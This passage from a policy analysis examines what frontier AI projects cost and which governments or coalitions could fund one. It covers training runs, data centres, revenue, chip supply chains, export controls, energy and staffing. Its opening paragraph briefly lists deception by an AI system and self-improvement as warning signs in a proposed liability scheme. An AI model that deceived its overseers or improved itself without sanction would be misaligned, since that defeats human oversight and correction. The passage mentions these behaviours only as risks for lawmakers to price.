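Here *H* is the harm to the victims, and *M* and *F* are numbers that lawmakers would choose, with *F* greater than 1. *N* is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the accident, such as deception by the system, self-improvement or careless monitoring by its owner. If the harm were $10 million, *M* $1 million and *F* 2, an accident involving three warning signs would cost the company (1 + 10) × 2³ = $88 million. This would give companies a reason to avoid the most dangerous designs before anything went badly wrong. But no company could pay for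 a catastrophe that destroyed a country, and compulsory insurance would help only until the insurer went bankrupt too.

In response to arguments like Thierer's, MacAskill says that competition itself can be dangerous, which is why he wants a monopoly. Forethought compares his international project with regulated private enterprise and concedes that the project could reduce innovation and concentrate power, though closer government involvement could improve security. MacAskill also worries about bureaucracy and bad decisions, and says he is not confident that the project is the better option.

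Thierer's side sees the American developers' frequent model releases as a sign of healthy competition. Someone who expects AGI to be hard to control would see them as a sign that companies have little time to check their work. The case for private development is strong as long as people can still correct AI's mistakes afterwards, but much weaker if one mistake could be permanent.

### Bargaining for access

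Countries without a leading developer could also let the Americans and Chinese build AGI and focus on buying it on good terms. Leicht still prefers this to the $500 billion project he described. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends a version of the buying strategy in which middle powers accept some dependence but make sure no single supplier or government can shut down their most important systems.

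Much of this is ordinary caution. Hospitals and power companies would set up their software so they could switch models or cloud providers. Governments would stockpile advanced chips and keep a model with published weights in reserve. They would also promise to buy from one another's companies, which would give those companies steady income and data from real use.

Brookings suggests that middle powers do some building themselves. They would share some large training runs and basic research, while each country develops its own applications. The plan would build on existing efforts such as Japan's Noetra, which has backing from 44 companies and organisations and is developing models for robots and industry. But Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it would still depend on American permission. Brookings thinks the strategy would cost several hundred billion dollars over several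 years, including energy and chipmaking, while the likeliest European and national sources could provide only tens of billions.

Bargaining also requires leverage, and Europe, Japan and South Korea have some because they supply chipmaking machines, memory chips and materials that American companies need. The Jacques Delors Institute's *Relearning the Language of Power* (2026), which is about trade in general, argues that Europe could use such chokepoints to deter pressure from both the United States and China. Brookings would rather not treat them as weapons, because that would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. It hopes that making the mutual dependence more visible will encourage restraint. This is safer, but countries will find it hard to bargain with goods they don't intend to withhold.

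The United States could resist even the milder strategy. Japan, South Korea and the EU have joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure AI supply chains. In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter saying that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with America's. The likely target was a new Chinese-led organisation, but Brookings points out that the wording could also cover a coalition of middle powers. It is unclear whether Washington sent the letter.

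In *The Middle Power Dilemma?*, Drezner relays the political scientist Michael Beckley's broader doubt about middle powers' bargaining power. During the Cold War, countries such as Egypt and India could extract aid and arms from the superpowers because their allegiance was valuable. Beckley argues that this no longer works so well, because the United States and China are competing for dominance within one world economy and have become more willing to pressure smaller countries. On this view, middle powers get more attention today because they are more exposed, and playing suppliers off against each other may require more bargaining power than they have.

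Beckley's argument applies less to a country that makes something irreplaceable. The Netherlands can offer ASML's machines, which are worth more to the United States than Dutch allegiance. But American export rules cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build with American technology, so the Dutch government may not fully control its best bargaining tool.

An access agreement also lasts only as long as the stronger side wants to keep it. If it lost access, a country that had stopped trying to build frontier AI could fall back on Chinese models with published weights, which are some months behind and might not always be free. That would be a minor problem if AI progressed steadily. But if a lead of a few months came to decide who held power, as Aschenbrenner expects, the agreement would do little to protect the country when it most needed access.

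### Five questions that divide these views

The disagreements come down to five questions. The first is who can pay, since government projects need public money every year, while Bostrom would have investors cover most of the cost. The second is who has the chips, electricity and skilled staff, and whether a group without the United States could get them. The third is whether countries in a joint project can divide the work without slowing it down. The fourth is whether members of a joint project, or foreign shareholders in an American company, would believe that whoever controlled AGI would still share the benefits once it existed. The fifth is whether members would keep to even a fair agreement once leaving it, or secretly building their own system, began to look more profitable.

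## What a frontier project costs and which governments could pay

Estimates of the cost of building frontier AI range from about half a billion dollars to a trillion, mostly because they cover different expenses. Some include only the final training run, while others add the experiments that come before it, the staff or the data centres. It is also easy to count the same money twice, because a developer that rents computing power pays for the data centre through its rent. A state that builds its own data centres has therefore already paid for most of its training.

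Better figures arrived in October 2026, when Anthropic published its accounts before listing on the stock market.

### Training runs and experiments

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, price a training run as if the developer rented every chip by the hour:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

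*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts the compute used to train Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in early 2025, at around 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Berg and Ho assume a chip that peaks at just under 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, runs at 15 to 35 percent of that speed during pre-training, and rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. On these assumptions, a run of that size costs between $0.5 billion and $2.2 billion.

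The experiments cost several times more than the final training runs. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, but about $500 million of that went on the final runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for small-scale tests, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed a similar pattern of spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6 percent of the research computing budget at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, so the total budget was roughly four to ten times the cost of the final runs.

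These shares are uncertain. MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent without its video models, whose training costs are hard to estimate. But all three developers spent most of the money working out what to train.

Anthropic's accounts are more recent. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Of this, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers and at least $5.93 billion to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. If final training runs took the same share as at the other three developers, they cost Anthropic between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion in those six months.

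These costs are growing quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

### Staff

Staff costs are harder to find, and Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's from its other expenses in 2025. The company's accounts do allow an upper limit for the first half of 2026. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026), Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $0.69 billion, so it spent $16.98 billion. Computing accounts for $8.95 billion. Fees to the cloud companies and other partners that resell Claude rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing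 opens the books* (2026). Subtracting both leaves

$16.98 billion − $8.95 billion − $2.7 billion = $5.33 billion

This has to cover staff, offices, lawyers and everything else. At that rate, Anthropic's staff cost less than $11 billion a year, whereas Leicht's budget for a middle-power project allows about $16 billion. His figure looks generous, though a new public laboratory might have to pay more than Anthropic to attract the same people.

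### One gigawatt of data centre

Engineers measure large data centres by the electrical power they can supply to their computers. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre in the United States costs $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The stockbroker Bernstein estimated the cost of a gigawatt at about $35 billion, while Nvidia put it at $50–60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an article on Investing.com. Nvidia's estimate may be based on later, more expensive chips.

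Spreading the construction cost over the working life of the equipment makes the total easier to compare with a government budget. Epoch AI estimates the annual cost at about $8.5 billion per gigawatt. That rises to about $13 billion if the chips last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven.

Electricity matters much less. Epoch AI assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, computers that draw 71 percent of their maximum power on average, and another 14 percent for cooling and other overheads. The yearly bill is then

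1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 = $0.59 billion

Doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of owning a data centre by only about 7 percent. High electricity prices are therefore a weak reason for Europe or Japan not to attempt a frontier project, although finding enough power at one site is a separate problem.

Leicht's project would need five to six gigawatts. At Epoch AI's estimated cost per gigawatt, this comes to $190–228 billion up front, well below Leicht's estimate of $275–300 billion. At Nvidia's, it would be $250–360 billion. Leicht's estimate falls within that range, so it looks reasonable.

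### What companies plan to spend

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year. After first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion in capital expenditure for 2026, and Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. These companies serve many customers, so this is far more than any single frontier model requires. Epoch AI notes that the leading laboratories do not use much of the world's AI computing power.

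The plans of individual developers are a fairer comparison. OpenAI reportedly expects to spend $856 billion on computing power through 2030. The contracts in Anthropic's filing, some of which run until 2036, add up to roughly $800 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. It estimates that the five largest contracts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything.

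By comparison, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of American GDP in its most expensive year, and NASA spent about 0.8 percent at the height of the Apollo programme. Berg and Ho convert these shares to about $122 billion and $244 billion a year in today's economy. Anthropic's five contracts alone would come to more than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project figure.

### How large an American project could be

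Berg and Ho used the Apollo figure to estimate the largest training run an American government project could manage. They assumed spending of $244 billion a year for three years, with 80 percent going to hardware, and chips that give 30 percent more computing power per dollar each year. They also assumed the project would use all its chips for 100 days on one run, at 40 percent of full speed and with lower-precision arithmetic that doubles the chips' output. That run would use about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

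A second method gave a similar answer. If the government gathered most of the AI chips that American companies were likely to buy from Nvidia, it would have the equivalent of about 27 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. These could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Berg and Ho's final estimate was 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and roughly two years ahead of the existing trend.

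They made this estimate in July 2025, and no such project has begun, so the date can no longer be met. An Apollo-sized budget also looks smaller now, at only about a third of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026. Pooling chips remains the government's main advantage. Berg and Ho estimate that merging the developers' computing power, with no extra spending, would make the largest project four to five times bigger and bring progress forward by about a year.

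They also leave out some likely problems, each of which would make the project smaller or slower. An order that large would push up the price of chips, a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply, and developers normally run a series of smaller tests before risking a very large run.

MacAskill's plan for an international project gives a higher figure still, with Forethought expecting the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. This makes most sense as the cost of the data centres, since $1 trillion would build about 26 gigawatts at Epoch AI's current price. It is five times the figure in ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*, which covers an earlier Epoch study of how much the leading machines could cost. MacAskill thinks governments would find it politically difficult to put $1 trillion into one project, so he wants an international project to start fairly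 soon, while the runs are cheaper.

### What different governments could afford

The table shows what yearly budgets of $50 billion, $100 billion and $200 billion would mean for different governments. OpenAI is spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, which would also cover the yearly cost of six gigawatts of data centres. Anthropic's five largest contracts would cost about $100 billion a year. A $200 billion budget would be nearly as large a share of the American economy as the Apollo programme was at its peak.

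In the last three columns, the first number is the budget as a share of GDP and the second is the budget relative to defence spending.

| | GDP | Defence spending | $50 billion a year | $100 billion a year | $200 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $30.5 trillion | $1,000 billion | 0.2% / 5% | 0.3% / 10% | 0.7% / 20% |
| EU | $21 trillion | $370 billion | 0.2% / 14% | 0.5% / 27% | 1.0% / 54% |
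| China | $19.4 trillion | $315 billion | 0.3% / 16% | 0.5% / 32% | 1.0% / 63% |
| Germany | $5.0 trillion | $90 billion | 1.0% / 56% | 2.0% / 111% | 4.0% / 222% |
| Japan | $4.3 trillion | $55 billion | 1.2% / 91% | 2.3% / 182% | 4.7% / 364% |
| Britain | $4.0 trillion | $80 billion | 1.3% / 63% | 2.5% / 125% | 5.0% / 250% |
| Gulf states | $2.4 trillion | $130 billion | 2.1% / 38% | 4.2% / 77% | 8.3% / 154% |
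| Canada | $2.3 trillion | $30 billion | 2.2% / 167% | 4.3% / 333% | 8.7% / 667% |
| South Korea | $1.9 trillion | $48 billion | 2.6% / 104% | 5.3% / 208% | 10.5% / 417% |

The GDP figures are round numbers, close to the International Monetary Fund's estimates for 2025. The defence figures are approximate levels for 2024, and several countries, including Germany, have since raised their budgets. The EU defence figure is the sum of its members' budgets. The Gulf row covers the six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council, and its defence figure is little better than a guess because some of them publish very little about their spending.

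The United States, China and Europe could each fund a $100 billion project with about half a percent of GDP or less. A $50 billion project would take a larger share of GDP in Germany, Japan or Britain than the Apollo programme took in the United States at its peak. Canada and South Korea would each have to spend more on such a project than on their armed forces.

Leicht claims that no middle power could fund a frontier project alone. The budget he estimates for one averages $125 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of German GDP and 2.9 percent of Japan's. Governments borrowed larger shares of GDP during the covid pandemic, so his claim is too strong if he means that they could not raise the money. It is much more convincing as a prediction that voters would not accept spending that much every year on a laboratory that might fail.

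Governments could afford the project much more easily together. The EU, Canada and Australia, which Leicht thinks could form a coalition at short notice, have a combined GDP of about $25 trillion. His project would cost them about 0.5 percent of it each year, which is between the peak annual shares of GDP spent on the Manhattan and Apollo projects. The EU's common budget is only about 1 percent of its members' GDP, so national governments would have to provide most of the EU's part and agree on who paid what.

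He also argues that middle powers' capital markets are too shallow for private investors to cover the cost. Their own developers do receive little private money, but these countries have savings. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic planned to offer its shares to the public in Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, Britain and parts of Europe. Much of the private money that might fund a rival to the American developers could go to those developers instead.

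Governments have been willing to spend far less on AI than they could afford. The EU and its members are offering up to €10 billion for AI gigafactories over several years, or about 0.05 percent of the EU's GDP for one year. The first awards under America's Genesis Mission totaled $320 million, less than OpenAI spends on computing in three days. The Gulf states could draw on their sovereign wealth funds as well as their yearly budgets, but Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX has used its money to buy a stake in Anthropic.

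A war or a cyberattack could quickly make a government more willing to pay. It could use the new money at once if it had already secured chips and sites, but if it started from nothing, it would probably spend the first year or two waiting for deliveries.

### What Europe's 100 million GPU-hours would buy

The governments behind the European Future AI Initiative may give its laboratory 100 million GPU-hours a year, equal to about 11,400 chips running all year. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and the laboratory achieves 40 percent of that speed, the yearly total is

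10⁸ hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is about seven times the training compute of GPT-4, which Berg and Ho estimate at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It is less than a third of the training compute of xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, which is usually estimated at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The laboratory could reach that size only by using its whole allowance for the year on one run. If it used 10 to 23 percent for final runs, as the three developers did, it would have between 1.4 × 10²⁵ and 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for them. Its largest finished model each year would take about as much compute to train as GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Better algorithms would make it much more capable than GPT-4, but it would still be far from the frontier.

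A speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second is typical of Nvidia's H100 generation, and newer chips can be many times faster, so the total could be much larger. At the rental prices Denain and Wu assume, the allowance would be worth $150–300 million a year. That is less than 1 percent of OpenAI's computing budget for 2026, but still useful for testing new methods.

### Whether only the United States and China can pay

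The best evidence that smaller budgets are enough comes from China. On cybersecurity tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 performs about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Z.ai disclosed spending $216 million on computing for research in the year to June 2025, less than a twentieth of what OpenAI spent in 2024. That figure excludes hardware Z.ai owns, and the company's spending has probably grown since, but Anthropic still spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax combined, by Epoch AI's count.

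Followers can save money because the leaders have already paid for the failed experiments. Sometimes it helps just to know that a method can work. Followers can also read published research, study how a leading model behaves, or train on its answers. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges with Claude for such training.

Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should therefore spend a larger share of their research budget on final runs. MiniMax spends a larger share than OpenAI, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it comes from only three companies.

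The cost of matching any particular model also falls over time as chips and algorithms improve. On Denain and Wu's assumptions, a developer could repeat GPT-4's training for $25–120 million, even without the better algorithms found since. Every government in the table could afford a developer that stayed six months to a year behind the leaders, even if it cost $2 billion a year, about 0.1 percent of South Korea's GDP.

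But following the frontier is different from running a frontier project. If the American developers blocked distillation and published less, followers would have to pay for more of the experiments themselves. A follower's budget also can't buy the lead that Aschenbrenner and MacAskill want.

For a government that wants to lead, the cost is rising fast. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. Even threefold growth can't last long, because it would take OpenAI from $50 billion in 2026 to $450 billion in 2028 and about $4 trillion in 2030. OpenAI reportedly plans to spend $856 billion. If that total covers the five years from 2026 and spending grows at a steady rate, it would rise about 65 percent a year and reach about $365 billion in 2030. This would be 1.2 percent of today's American GDP, 1.7 percent of the EU's and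 7.3 percent of Germany's.

On that path, a single middle power could not realistically keep up, and a European project would have to grow to a larger share of Europe's economy than Apollo was of the American economy at its peak. A government that approved a fixed $50 billion a year would match OpenAI's present spending at first but have about a seventh of OpenAI's budget by the end.

Europe's record supports the pessimists, and Leicht sums up the middle powers' efforts as "years of failure to even get close to the frontier". But the position of Mistral, the region's best-known developer, is weak evidence of what a well-funded European project could do, because Mistral has had far less money than its American competitors. ASML led a $2 billion investment in the company, whereas Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in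 Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

A government could pay the full price of a frontier project and still not get a frontier model. Two American companies have struggled despite having plenty of chips. Leicht points out that xAI now rents computing power to Anthropic, and that internal disputes have troubled Meta's AI laboratory.

### Customers' money

Unlike most proposed state projects, the leading companies have revenue. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to Moran (2026), *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. In the first half, 66 cents of each dollar of revenue remained after the cost of serving customers, partners' fees and marketing. That money paid for most of the company's research, and in the second quarter Anthropic made its first operating profit.

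If a government had run Anthropic's laboratory without any customers in the first half of 2026, it would have saved $2.4 billion in serving costs and about $2.7 billion in partners' fees, but lost $16.3 billion in revenue. Taxpayers would have had to cover a loss of about $12 billion, compared with Anthropic's actual operating loss of $0.7 billion.

Investors have risked less than the headlines suggest. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Most of its reported $80.7 billion loss for the half-year came from an accounting rule. Anthropic had borrowed from investors who could exchange their loans for shares, and as the company became more valuable, it had to record the increase in the loans' value as a loss.

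A state project could also sell access to its models, as MacAskill's would. Its revenue would depend on how it was set up. If the American government hired or took over an existing developer, it could keep that company's customers. A new European laboratory would have to win customers from OpenAI and Anthropic with a product that was worse for the first few years. A secret national project might have no customers at all, because the models the government most wanted to protect would be the ones people would pay most to use. Secrecy could easily cost a government tens of billions of dollars a year in lost sales.

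Company funding is risky in its own way because developers must order computing power years before they know what they can sell. Anthropic's five largest computing contracts total $103 billion a year, more than twice its annual revenue at the second quarter's pace. Its revenue growth slowed from about 140 percent in the second quarter to about 45 percent in the third. Amodei has said the company could go bankrupt if it bought computing power for tenfold yearly growth and got fivefold. A government can survive a bad forecast by borrowing or raising taxes.

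The cloud companies behind the developers are also stretching their finances. Epoch AI calculated in June that the capital expenditure of five of them was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, after which further growth would depend more on lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded that a shortage of finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, at least judging by Anthropic. If finance became the obstacle later, public money would matter far more than it does now.

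### Evidence that would settle it

The accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic over the next two years should show whether revenue from customers can cover the cost of the computing power they have ordered. If it can, private spending will probably grow beyond what any middle power could spend alone. If revenue falls well short, developers will have to cut back. Chips, data centres and researchers might then become much cheaper for governments, or the companies might ask for public money.

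The main indicator for followers is the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones. If the gap stayed near six months while the leaders' budgets tripled, that would be strong evidence that a modest public budget can buy a model close to the frontier. The evidence would be stronger still if American developers had stopped distillation in the meantime, or if the follower came from outside China. If the gap widened to two years, that would support the view that only the largest economies can take part.

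Willingness to pay is easier to test. No government has yet committed $50 billion a year to building a frontier model. A coalition could show it was serious by approving several years of funding at once and fixing each member's share in law.

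## Chips, electricity and staff

A government that approved $50 billion a year tomorrow would still have to wait for its chips. The newest AI chips need a fast memory called HBM4, and Samsung has already promised customers all the HBM4 it will make in 2027, according to the Russian technology site CNews. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's future in AI, argues that suppliers are already making AI chips at close to full capacity. A new buyer could therefore get most of its chips only if other buyers got fewer.

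The research firm DIGITIMES expects the industry to ship 26 million high-end AI chips in 2027, according to *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導*, an article on the Taiwanese news site UDN. The three million chips in Leicht's plan would be about 12 percent of that.

### From a Dutch machine to a finished chip

An American company such as Nvidia designs the chip. TSMC prints the design onto silicon wafers, mostly in Taiwan, using Dutch lithography machines. It then packages the processor with stacks of memory, most of which come from South Korea.

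Lithography machines use light to project the circuit pattern onto the wafer. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, according to *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* (Bakolia, 2026). The Dutch government could refuse to license their export. Developing a substitute would probably take many years, since China cannot buy EUV machines and has strong reasons to copy them, yet still has no commercial version. But an export ban would work slowly, because chip factories would keep using the machines they own. Withdrawing the ASML engineers who maintain the machines would affect production sooner. The older machines in Chinese factories would produce more faulty chips within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

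Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Taiwan could in principle withhold the chips, and China could cut off the supply with a blockade or an invasion. Insurance Journal (2026) reports a Bloomberg Economics estimate that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world economy $10.6 trillion in its first year.

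The United States could replace part of Taiwan's work in about two years. According to UDN's *供不應求 台積電3奈米全球大擴產*, TSMC plans to make 3-nanometre chips in Arizona from late 2027 and in Japan from 2028, though it introduces its newest processes in Taiwan. Packaging is harder to move. TSMC flies wafers from Arizona to Taiwan because all its packaging plants are there, according to TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026). Taiwanese analysts expect Intel's rival packaging method to handle the equivalent of 40,000 to 45,000 wafers a month in 2028, compared with 260,000 at TSMC by the end of that year.

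South Korea's SK Hynix makes more than half of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor in an AI chip. If South Korea withheld its memory, buyers would have to rely mainly on the American company Micron. Most new factories will not open until 2027 or 2028, and analysts expect supply to meet only about 60 percent of demand at the end of 2027, according to Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory this figure could fall to about 1 percent by 2028.

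The United States controls the chip designs. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, so if a country lost access to Nvidia, its best alternatives would also be American. A coalition could try to design its own chip, but it would still need TSMC and SK Hynix to make it.

### The queue in late 2026

SK Hynix has signed long-term contracts for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity and thinks the memory shortage could last through 2030, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). CNews describes the company's output as effectively sold out until 2029. Chipmakers now wait up to eight months for their own equipment, compared with three to six months previously, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. TSMC has reportedly stopped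 haggling over prices to get its tools on time.

Delay is costly because the industry is growing so quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. Over two years it would grow by a factor of

2^(24 ÷ 9) ≈ 6.3

An order equal to a tenth of the world's new computing power today would be less than a sixtieth of it by then.

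Governments do have one advantage as customers. Forethought suggests they could commit to buying a very large number of chips at a future date, which would make it less risky for Nvidia and TSMC to expand. This would help a government planning several years ahead, but not one responding to a sudden crisis.

### How American rules reach foreign goods

The United States can block many sales between two other countries. Its main legal tool is the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to certain goods that foreigners make with American technology. TSMC relies on American machines and design software, so even a chip it made in Taiwan for a European customer could need a licence from Washington. *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (Swanson, 2025) describes an earlier attempt to use the foreign direct product rule for AI chips worldwide.

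In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended its controls to the use of chips after delivery. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the limit is

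12,000,000 ÷ (989 × 16) ≈ 758 chips

The rule can also cover chips already in a foreign data centre if the owner starts renting them to a Chinese customer. The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had previously advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing power.

The rule targets China, but it also matters to a middle-power project because it requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and officials can add other countries to the list. Washington would therefore not need a new law to restrict a coalition's supply. But the rule also formally scrapped the Biden administration's worldwide limits on chip exports. Swanson reports that one official reason was diplomatic tension with partners that the limits had given "second-tier"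 status, so complaints from allies can have some influence.

Buyers can evade these controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, about a third of the country's computing power, though the figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that Chinese companies also rent about a fifth of their computing power abroad, and questions whether the Commerce Department will enforce the new rule. Smuggling would be much less useful to a coalition of democracies, which would have to build its data centres openly and account for its spending.

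### Where the computing power is

The United States accounts for 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 and China for 10 percent, according to figures Epoch AI published on 27 October 2026, which combine customs records with domestic production data. The American share was 60 to 63 percent in each year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data. China received 18 percent of the chips, but they were less powerful on average.

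*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used an older method, counting known clusters, and put the American share at about 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15 percent. Germany, Japan and France, which used to lead in scientific supercomputing, had very little.

China's share is the least certain. Europe 2031 puts it at about 11 percent by the electrical power of the chips but 5 percent in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. That would be about 16 percent of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counts worldwide. ChinaTalk is confident in its figure only to within an order of magnitude.

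Europe 2031 estimates that Europe has roughly 5 percent of the world's computing power. Much of the computing power outside the United States belongs to American companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, which tracks purchases of the main brands of chip. A European government could seize an American data centre on its territory in an emergency, but it would then have trouble getting spare parts, software updates or more chips.

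### Where a gigawatt could go

The largest projects need several gigawatts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading machine of 2030 will need nine. Leicht's project would need five or six, whereas Europe 2031 expects all of Europe's AI data centres to reach about two by the end of 2026. The main candidates to host such a project differ widely:

| Host | Main attraction | Sites | Main difficulty |
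|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Relatively cheap power, large gas supply | The world's largest AI data centre | Reliance on Chinese batteries and energy equipment |
| China | Enormous generating capacity | Huawei's centre in Inner Mongolia, 7% as powerful as the largest American one | Too few advanced chips |
| Gulf states | Money and energy | 5 GW planned in the United Arab Emirates, 3.5 GW in Saudi Arabia | War in the region |
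| France | Steady nuclear power | Gigawatt-scale plans, and 37% of Europe's expected capacity in 2031 | Most of it does not exist yet |
| Nordic countries | Hydropower | Much of Europe's present AI capacity | Smaller individual sites |
| Canada | Political ties with Europe | Plans for 2.4 GW and 1.2 GW | Most of it does not exist yet |

Forethought thinks electricity is generally cheaper and easier to expand in the United States than in the other likely members of an allied project. American developers also arrange their own supply. In June, Chevron agreed to sell Microsoft electricity for a very large data centre in Texas, according to Semafor's *China’s green energy exports to US grow*. The same article describes growing American demand for Chinese batteries. The Gulf has the largest single plan outside the United States and China, but Epoch AI warned in April that a long crisis in the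 Strait of Hormuz could slow construction there and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

For a coalition without the United States, France looks like the strongest candidate for host because it could supply steady power to a large site. The Nordic countries might suit several smaller sites.

Speed is harder to compare than power supply. Large data centres usually take several years from decision to opening, although the fastest builders have done it in about four months. Europe 2031 forecasts that if Europe decided in 2026 to add capacity, most of it would open in 2030 or 2031. It leaves open whether European sites would get electricity sooner or later than sites in other Western countries. Some old industrial areas in Germany and Poland could save time because they already have gigawatt-scale grid connections.

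Governments have more power over siting than over chips. Forethought points out that governments could commission power stations, waive environmental restrictions and redirect electricity from other users. Voters may object to all three, which is presumably why Leicht's budget includes so much for compensation.

### Researchers and what they know

China and the United States have the most top AI researchers, according to a count by *The Economist* cited in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026). It is based on papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and where their authors work. The count is a better guide to the size of each country's talent pool than to who can train a frontier model, because companies keep much of their best work out of conference papers.

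Pay is an obstacle for governments. Leicht proposes paying senior researchers $5–8 million a year, but ordinary US civil-service salaries stop at roughly $200,000. A government can avoid this limit by hiring a company, as MacAskill proposes, or by setting up a separate one, as the European Future AI Initiative is doing. Higher pay may not be enough, because Forethought thinks some of the best American researchers might be reluctant to work for a government project.

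Outsiders cannot easily tell how much unpublished knowledge these researchers have. Anyone can run a model from its published weights, but cannot learn from them how the developer chose its training data or which experiments failed. Experiments take most of a developer's research computing, so this knowledge could be worth billions of dollars.

Yet it does not seem to keep competitors away for long. The best Chinese models are only six or seven months behind, despite having far less computing power, though distillation partly explains how they keep up. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it had a model near the frontier by early 2025. It used many chips and hired experienced researchers from other laboratories, who brought their knowledge with them. A middle-power project could recruit in the same way, but the US government might try to stop it. American export rules can cover technical knowledge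 as well as goods, and the order against Fable 5 applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees.

### Whether the chokepoints give middle powers leverage

The shortage strengthens MacAskill's argument that countries in the chip supply chain could bargain for a place in an American-led project. No American company can replace ASML, and a buyer that lost its supply of Korean memory chips could not easily find more. In Europe 2031's optimistic scenario, Europe uses its position in the supply chain to get more American chips and triples its share of the world's computing power to 15 percent by 2031.

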